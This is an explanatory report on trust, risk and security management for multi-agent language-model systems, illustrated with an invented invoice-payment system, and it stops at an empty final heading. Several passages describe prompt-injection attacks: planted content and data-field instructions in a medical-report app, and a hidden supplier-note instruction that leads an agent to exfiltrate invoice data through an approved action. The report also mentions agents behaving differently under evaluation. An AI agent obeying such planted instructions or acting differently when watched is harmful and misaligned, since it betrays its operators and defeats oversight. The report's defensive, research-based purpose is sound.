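# Trust, risk and security management for multi-agent systems built on large language models

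## How multi-agent systems built on language models work

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, tasks or stored data to complete a piece of work. In the systems companies now deploy, each agent is usually an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next action. Companies give these systems access to mailboxes, customer records and bank accounts, so they need a way to keep the systems reliable and secure. Trust, risk and security management (TRiSM), named by the research firm Gartner, is a framework for doing this. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to groups of LLM agents and divides the work into areas of responsibility, called pillars.

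Large companies are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The figures are self-reported, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and a company can scale agents without having any of them work together. Official UK figures suggest more limited use. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that in June 2026 about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI and 18% used large language models. Only 10% of the businesses using AI reported using it extensively. The ONS gives no separate figure for agents, but firms that run LLM agents should mostly fall within the 18%.

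### The agent loop

Every LLM agent runs the same basic cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user might, for example, ask Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

1. The program assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working environment, and the user's request.
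2. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to open the documentation file.
3. The program executes the call.
4. The program appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software changes files and moves money in step 3, so that step is a natural place for a control.

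Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\pi$ is the decision function that the language model supplies, $\alpha_t$ is the action it picks, $E$ is the environment, $o_t$ is what the environment returns, and $\oplus$ means "append". Since each choice depends on the whole history, an early mistake can affect every later decision. The history also mixes the owner's instructions with whatever a web page or an e-mail contained. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should have, but the model still receives all the items as one sequence.

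### Memory, tools and human approval

That history is the agent's short-term memory, and it has a fixed limit. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces the history with a shorter version, as Bolin explains, and the agent bases its later decisions on that version.

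Long-term memory is stored outside the model, often in a vector database. The database finds stored passages similar to the current text, and the program adds them to the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product already in use, in which the lead agent saves its plan to external memory at the start because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. When several agents can read or write the same store, it becomes a shared memory, and what one agent writes may appear in another agent's prompt much later.

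Tools determine what an agent can do. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes between an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself what steps to take. An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space even if it plans freely. The Model Context Protocol is now a common standard for linking agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol is one for linking agents to each other. Connecting a tool to an agent does not automatically extend the agent's protections to that tool. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

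People take part in these systems at approval points. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement, from most to least. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can step in at any time. In the third, the agent stops only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person only observes, perhaps checking the records afterwards.

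### Chains, orchestrators and peers

A system with several agents needs a structure that determines what each agent passes to which others. The simplest is a chain, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A chain suits work with a known sequence of steps.

In the second common arrangement, a central agent or program called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other agents see only their own parts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that if the orchestrator divides the task badly, all the work that follows suffers. The other agents generally lack the view of the whole task that might let them notice the mistake.

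In a network of peers, agents message one another directly, hand over work and try to agree on an answer without a central coordinator. This gives the group more chances to bring in different information, but also to reinforce a shared mistake.

Real systems mix the patterns. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent creates subagents to search in parallel, and then a separate agent adds citations, as in a chain. The messages between these agents matter a great deal. Anthropic found that when the lead agent gave only short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, the subagents lacked the rest of its context, and one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

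The value of extra agents depends on the task. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, but also that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a web-search test. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Kim and colleagues tried to control for this by giving single agents and groups the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps, and compared them over 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The table shows four of their six benchmarks. "Separate agents" worked in parallel without communicating, and a final step only joined their outputs together. None of the arrangements was a simple chain.

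| Task | One agent's score | Separate agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Step-by-step planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on in parallel, but the planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, do not. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a group spent its budget passing around jobs that did not need to be separate. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. The models they tested, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, and their statistical model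 explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% line is a rough guide at best. If it holds even roughly, better models weaken the performance case for multi-agent systems. Organisations also end up with these systems for other reasons. Reid and colleagues observe that departments automate their own work independently, and their agents then have to interact, for example when the personnel agent needs something from the IT agent.

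### An invented example: paying an invoice

Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the ordinary uses of LLM agents. A hypothetical company has set up four agents for this task. An intake agent reads e-mails from suppliers. A records agent holds supplier details, purchase orders and bank data. A payments agent can send money, but a clerk must approve any payment over £10,000. An orchestrator assigns the work, and all four agents share a memory.

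One morning Calder Print, a regular supplier, e-mails an invoice for £12,400 for catalogues.

1. The e-mail's arrival triggers the orchestrator, which asks the intake agent to extract the details.
2. The intake agent opens the attachment and writes the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the order number to the shared memory.
3. The orchestrator asks the records agent to check the entry. The records agent finds the matching order, confirms that the warehouse has logged the delivery, and adds a note that the invoice is in order, with a reference to the bank account on file.
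4. The payments agent reads both entries and drafts a transfer.
5. Because the amount exceeds £10,000, the payment software holds the draft. The clerk sees the supplier, the amount and the records agent's note, and approves.
6. The payments agent sends the money and writes the bank's confirmation to the shared memory. The orchestrator closes the task.

Nothing has gone wrong, and the clerk has spent perhaps a minute on it. The work also took a dozen or more model decisions, in four separate loops.

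### Why a group differs from one agent run several times

Suppose instead that the company ran three copies of the intake agent on the same invoice and took the majority reading. If each copy misreads the amount 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least two of the three go wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Now put three different agents in a row, each with a 5% chance of introducing an error that nobody catches. The chance that the final result contains an error is about 14%. (Independence is generous to the three copies. Agents that run on the same model tend to stumble over the same inputs.)

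The arithmetic differs in the second case because outputs become inputs. The payments agent never sees Calder Print's e-mail, only an entry in the shared memory, which it takes to be the amount. Checks along the way, such as the records agent's comparison with the purchase order, can stop an error from being passed on. Kim and colleagues found something similar. From the agents' execution records, they estimated that coordination failures compounded by a factor of 17.2 among separate agents, against 4.4 under an orchestrator that reviewed the work. The overall rate of failed tasks in multi-agent systems was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The separate agents also had no vote or comparison at the end that could have caught errors.

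Permissions also combine. The intake agent reads text from strangers but cannot move money, while the payments agent can move money but reads no outside mail. The system as a whole does both, and the shared memory creates a path from a stranger's e-mail to the company's bank account. This path exists even though each agent seems sensibly limited on its own. IMDA counts the ability to give each agent its own narrow permissions as an advantage of using several agents.

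No component has access to that whole path either. The orchestrator receives tasks and reports, the records agent receives one entry to check, and the clerk receives a summary that the agents wrote. Reid and colleagues describe the consequence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Testing each agent alone will therefore miss some failures. Anthropic encountered a mild form of this when small changes to its lead agent unpredictably altered the subagents' behaviour.

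### Trust, threats and risk

After six months without a wrong payment, the clerk may start to approve drafts at a glance. The clerk's growing trust is, on its own, little evidence of how well the system works. Raza and colleagues define trust as a user's willingness to rely on an AI system, and trustworthiness as whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve it. Users can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A change of model might make the system worse overnight while the clerk keeps approving drafts at a glance, or a nervous company might recheck by hand every line from a system that rarely errs. A clean record is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness here than with ordinary software, because a language model's output involves chance and the system may handle the same invoice differently on a second run.

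Engineers also say that one agent "trusts" another, meaning only that one program accepts another's output without checking it. This can happen without anyone planning it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from allied countries, describes a scenario in which other agents gradually come to rely on whatever a procurement agent produces.

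Security work also distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and risk, words that people often use interchangeably. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as a fraudster who wants the company's money, or a blurred scan that turns £1,240 into £12,400. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm, such as a records agent that skips the comparison with the purchase order. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which IMDA calls likelihood and impact. Some features of an agent raise both. For example, access to outside systems makes an attack more likely because hostile text can get in, and more damaging because data can get out.

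Distinguishing between threats, vulnerabilities and risks helps in choosing a remedy. The company cannot eliminate fraudsters, but it can remove a vulnerability by making the comparison with the purchase order compulsory. Or it can lower the clerk's threshold from £10,000 to £2,000, which leaves the threat and the vulnerability in place but reduces the largest single payment that can go out without a person checking it. Reid and colleagues add the term "failure mode" for a specific way a system fails, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order. A failure mode becomes a statement of risk once someone has estimated how often it happens and what it costs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a system that holds bank details and sends money does not easily fit that description.

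## What the pillars are and how they divide the work

Gartner developed AI TRiSM for AI models in general, not specifically for groups of agents. In the IBM explainer *What is AI TRiSM?*, Gomstyn and Jonker quote a Gartner definition that lists several aims, including governance, fairness and reliability, and four kinds of technique for achieving them. The techniques are making models explainable, protecting data, model operations (ModelOps), and resisting adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. ModelOps covers the versioning, testing, release, monitoring, rollback and retirement of models. The four techniques correspond to the pillars of explainability, privacy, ModelOps and security, while governance appears only among the aims.

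Gartner (2023) set out five tasks for a company's head of information security: list the AI the company uses and make sure the company can explain it, teach staff about the risks, build risk management into model operations, protect the company's data, and defend its models against attack. Only staff training has no counterpart among the four techniques. The Gartner analyst Jeremy D'Hoinne added that security staff need help from colleagues in legal, compliance, IT and data teams. Gartner also predicted that by 2026, companies that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement in adoption, business goals and user acceptance. The announcement didn't explain how Gartner reached that figure, and "business goals" is too vague for anyone to check the prediction now.

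### From pillars to layers

In February 2025 Gartner divided the same ground differently, in a guide to the products on sale. According to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, the guide describes four layers of technical capability. The top two are new to AI, and the bottom two are traditional technology that vendors have adapted to it. In the invoice system from the previous section, they might look like this:

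- AI governance: a register of the four agents, with each one's permissions and the employee responsible for it.
- Runtime inspection and enforcement: software that examines each draft transfer before it goes out, and blocks it if the bank account differs from the one on file.
- Information governance: rules on who and what can open the supplier files and bank data.
- Infrastructure: protection for the servers and passwords the agents depend on.

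PointGuard AI, another vendor, instead counts five layers. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists five technology functions, one of which is ordinary protection that isn't specific to AI, such as a firewall. The disagreement with the other descriptions seems to be only over whether that protection gets its own layer.

The pillars group work by purpose, while the layers group it by the kind of product a company would buy. One product can serve several purposes. Access rules on the supplier files, for instance, help with both privacy and security. *Gartner AI TRiSM*, a page on a third-party wiki for security buyers, calls TRiSM "less a technical framework and more a procurement-organization lens". It also quotes a Gartner guide from February 2026 that adds "guardian agents", AI agents that supervise other agents, as a blend of the top two layers.

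The newer scheme also puts more weight on what happens while the system runs. Part of the reason may be Gartner's forecast that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information, and from misguided AI behaviour, with malicious attacks causing the rest. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* repeats the forecast, along with Gartner's notice that its research is opinion and should not be taken as fact. Monitaur and Palo Alto Networks both sell products in this market, and the guide names Monitaur as a representative vendor. The layers describe the products on sale reasonably well, but neither the layers nor the forecast is evidence that those products work.

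### Adapting the pillars to groups of agents

Raza and colleagues returned to the older scheme. Their review searched five publishers' and preprint libraries and Google Scholar for work from January 2022 to May 2025, with a few earlier papers for background. The search terms paired words for agents with words such as "trust", "security", "privacy" and "explainability". The reviewers shortlisted 250 papers from their titles and abstracts, then kept 180 after reading them in full. Four reviewers independently rated each paper low, medium or high on four criteria: clear objectives, well-documented methods, real engagement with at least one of the topics, and a contribution to governing agents. They excluded papers with more than two low ratings, or kept them only as context. Raza and colleagues report checking agreement between reviewers on a subset of papers, but they don't give a figure for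 it or say how many papers the searches first returned.

The review is a good guide to which controls researchers have proposed under each pillar. Its 180 papers are limited evidence for the pillars themselves, because the pillars were already in the research questions and search terms, so the reviewers were bound to find papers that fitted them. The review contains no experiment, and it cannot show that these pillars are better than other categories or that a company using them has fewer failures.

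Each pillar is easiest to understand as a question about the system. The measures below come from the review, but the questions and invoice examples are illustrations added for this report.

| Pillar | Question | A control in the invoice system | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Why did the system do that? | A trail from each payment back to the order and the e-mail | Fidelity and sufficiency of explanations; a human-trust score |
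| ModelOps | What has changed, and does it still work? | A test run on old invoices before any new model goes live | Time to detect and repair faults; change in accuracy; share of tests passed |
| Security | Can someone turn the system against its owner? | No access to the payment tool for the intake agent | Attack success rate; time to detection; severity of weaknesses |
| Privacy | Who can see personal data, and for how long? | Only five invoice details copied into shared memory | Leakage rate; differential-privacy budget; share of access audits passed |
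| Governance | Who decides, and who answers for the result? | The clerk's approval above £10,000 | None |

For explainability, Raza and colleagues recommend logs of the agents' reasoning, maps of which agent depends on which, and counterfactual tests. A counterfactual test removes or changes one agent's contribution and reruns the task. If the payments agent drafts the same transfer without the records agent's note, the note did not affect the decision, even if it reassured the clerk.

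The suggested human-trust score is a poor fit here because a clerk who approves everything at a glance would raise the score. Fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, is closer to what the company needs to know but much harder to measure.

ModelOps covers more in a multi-agent system than it does for a single model. The review calls for version numbers on the agents' prompts and the orchestration, and recommends simulating the whole group of agents before a release. Rewording one sentence of the orchestrator's instructions therefore counts as a release, and the company should be able to undo it.

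Security covers filtering incoming text, encrypting messages between agents, sandboxing tools, detecting unusual behaviour with software, and least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs. Privacy includes methods that most companies using agents could not apply themselves. Differential privacy, for example, usually adds random noise during a model's training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result, and this limit is called the "budget". A company that rents its model from a developer does not control the training, but it can practise data minimisation, which means passing on and keeping only the data a task requires.

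The review gives no measures for governance because its table of pillars has no row for it. A separate table lists eight components of governance, from regulatory compliance to incident response, and suggests tools for each, but gives no way to tell whether any of them is working.

### One log, several pillars

Most controls fit clearly under one pillar, but the log of what the agents did fits under several. Raza and colleagues list reasoning logs under explainability, audit trails under security, audit logs under privacy and auditable workflows under governance. The ModelOps team would also want the log, to check whether accuracy is drifting.

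Suppose Calder Print's e-mail ends with an apology that the invoice is late because the bookkeeper, whom it names, has been in hospital. The intake agent writes its five details to the shared memory and leaves out the apology. But the agent's prompt contained the whole e-mail, and Raza and colleagues recommend that organisations log every decision, action and message between agents, together with the context or prompt behind it. If the company follows this recommendation, the log it keeps for accountability will contain health information about another firm's employee.

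There are good reasons to keep the full text. If the intake agent misreads an amount, investigators need the exact text the model received. After a suspected attack, the hostile text may have been in the part of the e-mail that the agent seemed to ignore. The privacy team has an equally good reason to delete the apology, since nobody needs it to pay an invoice.

The review recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter afterwards, possibly on a blockchain, and having agents forget or redact personal details once a task is over. The second recommendation concerns the agents' memory, but a log can contain the same private details, such as the bookkeeper's hospital stay. Raza and colleagues do not discuss what to do when the two recommendations conflict.

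A workable compromise is to keep two records. A permanent log holds the time, the agent, the five details, the clerk's approval and a cryptographic hash of the e-mail, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The e-mail goes into a restricted store that deletes it after, say, 90 days. Until then, an investigator can see everything. Afterwards, the hash can confirm that a copy from the supplier is genuine, but if no copy turns up, nobody can find out why the agent read £12,400. A shorter period protects the bookkeeper better but makes a slow fraud harder to trace. The number of days is a judgement that technical facts can't settle, so someone with authority over both the security and privacy teams has to choose it.

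### Four pillars or five

That choice belongs to governance, and the review is inconsistent about where governance sits. The body of the preprint names four pillars and leaves governance out, but the conclusion says there are four and then lists five, ending with governance. A panel that matches the pillars to laws and standards labels governance a pillar, while the architecture diagram shows it as a plane that cuts across everything else. The abstract of the version published in *AI Open* in 2026 avoids the problem. There, Raza and colleagues name four pillars and "their Lifecycle Governance" without stating how many pillars there are. The preprint's abstract uses the same phrase.

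The confusion probably comes from the Gartner definition that IBM quotes, in which governance is something the four techniques help to achieve. Judging by the log, governance has its own controls, such as the £10,000 threshold, and also settles disputes between the other pillars. A company that treats governance only as a layer over everything may leave nobody in particular responsible for it. But if governance is just one of five pillars, the person in charge of it may lack the authority to overrule the head of security.

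Other labels in the preprint overlap too. It gives the objective of ModelOps as "lifecycle governance", so a ModelOps team and a governance team could each assume that the other will decide when to roll back a bad release. One of the four layers in the architecture diagram is the agents' planning and reasoning, where a reader would expect application security. Security appears in the diagram mainly as a gateway between the agents and outside tools. A company should not copy the diagram as it stands, but it can fix all of these problems by naming an owner for each control.

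### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The preprint also wrongly links explainability to an "Explain" function in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST does list being explainable and interpretable among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which is probably the source of the error.

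NIST's functions are activities, whereas most of the pillars are subjects, so every pillar needs all four functions. For privacy in the invoice system, mapping means finding out what personal data suppliers put in their e-mails, and measuring means checking how much of it reaches the shared memory. Managing means deciding what to do about that data, perhaps redacting it, and governing means having a policy and a person responsible for it. A company could draw a grid with pillars down the side and functions along the top, and look for empty cells. The NIST framework is voluntary and does not specify which products to buy.

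ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that it meets the requirements. The certificate covers how the organisation works rather than the behaviour of each AI system, so a certified company could still have an invoice system that pays the wrong supplier, though it should have a procedure for noticing and correcting the fault.

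TRiSM focuses more on technical controls than the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 does. Gartner now recommends that a company first assign accountability and set policies, then make an inventory of its AI, and then tighten access to its data. TRiSM technology comes in at the fourth step, to support and enforce the policies, and the fifth is continuing monitoring and testing. Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* likewise presents it as a way for companies to see what AI they have, understand its risks and control its behaviour while it runs. On this reading, a company can use all three together, with the NIST framework to work out its risks, ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the people, and TRiSM to check that it has the technical controls. Raza and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include governance boards and legal compliance, so their version overlaps much more with NIST and ISO.

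### The case for using the pillars

The best argument for the pillars is that they cover work that a list of attacks leaves out. Raza and colleagues compared their review with ten earlier surveys of LLM agents. By their own scoring, three of the ten dealt explicitly with threats, one dealt partly with governance over a system's life, and none dealt with explainability. They gave their own review full marks in every column. The invoice company would learn about forged e-mails from a survey of threats, but it would be less likely to learn who reruns the tests when the developer updates the model, or who can switch the payments agent off on a Sunday.

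Raza and colleagues concede that many of the controls have little real-world validation and that researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories or on narrow tasks. They also warn that companies without the right skills may adopt TRiSM only superficially.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) took an insecure application that writes medical reports, redesigned it along TRiSM lines, and tested both versions with five language models. The tests covered 800 reports and 500 attempted attacks. Attacks that planted false content in the documents the system looked up succeeded 31% of the time before the redesign and 10% after. For attacks that put instructions in data fields, the success rate fell from 42% to 25%. The redesign also removed a third attack route, through the user's network connection. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%.

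Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report. Limits on permissions do little against such attacks, because the application is supposed to write diagnoses. The invoice system has the same weakness, because the payments agent needs permission to pay suppliers and can use it to pay the wrong amount. Kearns concludes that clinical outputs need a check that does not depend on the language model. The experiment compared an insecure design with a secure one, but did not include a redesign based on the NIST framework or an ordinary security checklist. It is therefore evidence for the controls, but only weak evidence for TRiSM as a way of choosing them.

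## Governance: authority, approval and accountability

Governance means deciding which tasks agents may do, who may authorise those tasks, who answers for the results, and how the organisation enforces its rules. For the invoice company, that includes setting the £10,000 threshold and choosing how long to keep suppliers' e-mails. Someone must also fund the controls and check that they still work.

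Accountability, responsibility and liability are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things when something goes wrong. Suppose the payments agent sends £12,400 to a fraudster instead of Calder Print. The finance director is accountable, and must explain the loss to the board and put it right. Responsibility is for particular tasks. An engineer was responsible for maintaining the records agent's checks, and the clerk for reviewing the draft. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, and it depends on contracts and the law. The company may still owe Calder Print the money even if every employee followed procedure. An agent can't answer to a board or pay damages, so the company has to assign these roles to people.

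### Singapore's framework

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is guidance, with no legal force, and covers four areas:

1. Assess the risks before deployment, and limit them through the system's design.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable for what the agents do.
3. Use technical controls, testing and monitoring throughout the system's life.
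4. Tell users what the agents can do, and train them to supervise the agents.

IMDA judges the risk of a proposed use largely by what the agent can access, whether its actions can be undone, and how freely it can choose its own steps. Access to sensitive data and the power to take irreversible actions make a failure more damaging. Greater autonomy, complex tasks and interactions between agents make a failure more likely. The payments agent follows a fixed procedure but moves money, so its failures are likely to be rare but expensive. To limit such risks in advance, IMDA recommends giving each agent few tools, making it follow a set procedure where possible, and having a way to take it offline. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

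Dayos, a business software company, applied this approach to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

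The scoring overstates how reversible requests for access to systems are. Dayos lets the agent handle these requests because it rates them as fully reversible, but a person still knows what they have read after an engineer withdraws their access. The agent also asks the user to confirm each proposed action, but for an access request the user is the person who wants the access. Reviewers audit only a sample of these decisions afterwards. According to IMDA's case study, the new system saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study includes no error rates.

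IMDA also identifies coordination problems in multi-agent systems. A customer-service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints while another agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks them. Departments can also keep creating agents until nobody knows how many the organisation has. IMDA recommends a central register, limits on shared memory, and tests of the whole group as well as of each agent. It also recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text. In the invoice system, the intake agent could then pass on an amount and a date, but not a paragraph where a supplier might have hidden an instruction. IMDA acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk.

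### The agencies' stricter advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are more cautious. They want organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including a tendency to follow instructions hidden in an e-mail. Every tool and data source also gives an attacker another way in, and a fault in one component can spread to others. The agencies doubt that organisations can test for these problems reliably yet, partly because an agent may behave differently under evaluation. Until testing methods and standards improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

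IMDA starts from the benefits of agents and accepts that some risk always remains, so it lets each organisation decide how much it can tolerate. IMDA and the agencies probably differ partly because they write for different readers. The agencies write largely for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, where a failure could harm people who had no say in accepting the risk. A company has more right to accept a risk of losing £12,400 of its own money.

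The agencies' guidance isn't entirely consistent. It recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but also requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which such agents should never attempt. Approval still makes sense as a barrier in case a system drifts into riskier work. For the invoice company, a sensible compromise would be to let agents read and match invoices but leave the transfer to ordinary software and a person, since sending money to a known account doesn't need a language model. The records agent would still handle bank data, so this system wouldn't fully follow the agencies' advice.

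Accountability is one of the agencies' main concerns. In one of their scenarios, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. Each agent made a small decision with limited information, and the logs are fragmented. Agents may also have passed work to subagents without an operator noticing. Running the task again may not reproduce the error. The company then can't explain what happened, or show an auditor that it followed the rules.

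Better tracing would help, but a company can settle who is accountable without it. If the finance director answers for the whole invoice system, they are still accountable when nobody can find the faulty agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend writing such ownership into policy. IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users. Without a clear division, the blame may fall on the clerk, who handled the payment last. That would be unfair if the clerk saw only a summary that the agents wrote.

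### What the approver needs to see

IMDA recommends approval points for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. It counts payments as irreversible. Read strictly, this means a person should approve every payment, but IMDA also describes systems that need approval only above a set amount. A threshold like the company's £10,000 is therefore a judgement about which payments need a person's attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators must make that judgement, not the agent. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA advises refusing it by default.

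An approver can check everything in a request and still miss a problem in the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file would refuse.

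Hossain and colleagues tested four designs for presenting requests like this. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, assigned 20 to each design, and showed each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
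| Also the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped considerably. Organising it around the effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more). Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one bad invoice in a thousand.

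Approval prompts in products on the market tend to show less than the better designs did. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most consist of a raw command on a single line. A better screen for the invoice clerk would add the account number in the draft transfer, the date that number last changed, and the original invoice, all taken directly from the bank software and the e-mail. The design by Hossain and colleagues likewise relies on a separate record of what the agent did and ignores the agent's own description.

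### Why more requests can make a system less safe

A fuller screen takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests would take the clerk more than four and a half hours a day, and the clerk would be strongly tempted to approve them at a glance. This problem is usually called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard it as a core vulnerability.

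*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer's attention declines as the workload grows, and concludes that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. To take an invented example, suppose five of 500 draft payments are fraudulent. If software sends a clerk the 50 most suspicious drafts, including four of the five frauds, and the clerk catches 90% of those four, the company stops 3.6 frauds on average. If the clerk receives all 500 drafts and catches only half the frauds, the company stops 2.5. Whether more review makes a system less safe depends on how quickly attention declines, which the paper modelled without studying human reviewers.

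*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The figures don't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong, since people rarely report sessions without problems.

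An obvious remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved or rejected each action, and others relied on automatic review by a model. The rest set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

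The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they gave worse protection. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among participants who used the rules than among those who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

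Approval fatigue doesn't explain this result well, because the people with fewer prompts did worse. The three designs differed in several ways, and Yan did not try to establish which difference mattered. Participants in Yan's study and in the study by Hossain and colleagues made at most 18 decisions each, so neither experiment is good evidence about a clerk who has been approving invoices for six months.

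Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, can also cause careless approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants weren't supervising agents, but the clerk has a similar incentive, because approving a payment takes one click while rejecting it may mean phoning Calder Print.

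IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they respond, to check whether oversight still works. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, because even a careful clerk would approve nearly everything if nearly every draft were correct. The company would learn more by occasionally adding a test invoice with a known fault and seeing whether the clerk catches it.

### Rules that software enforces

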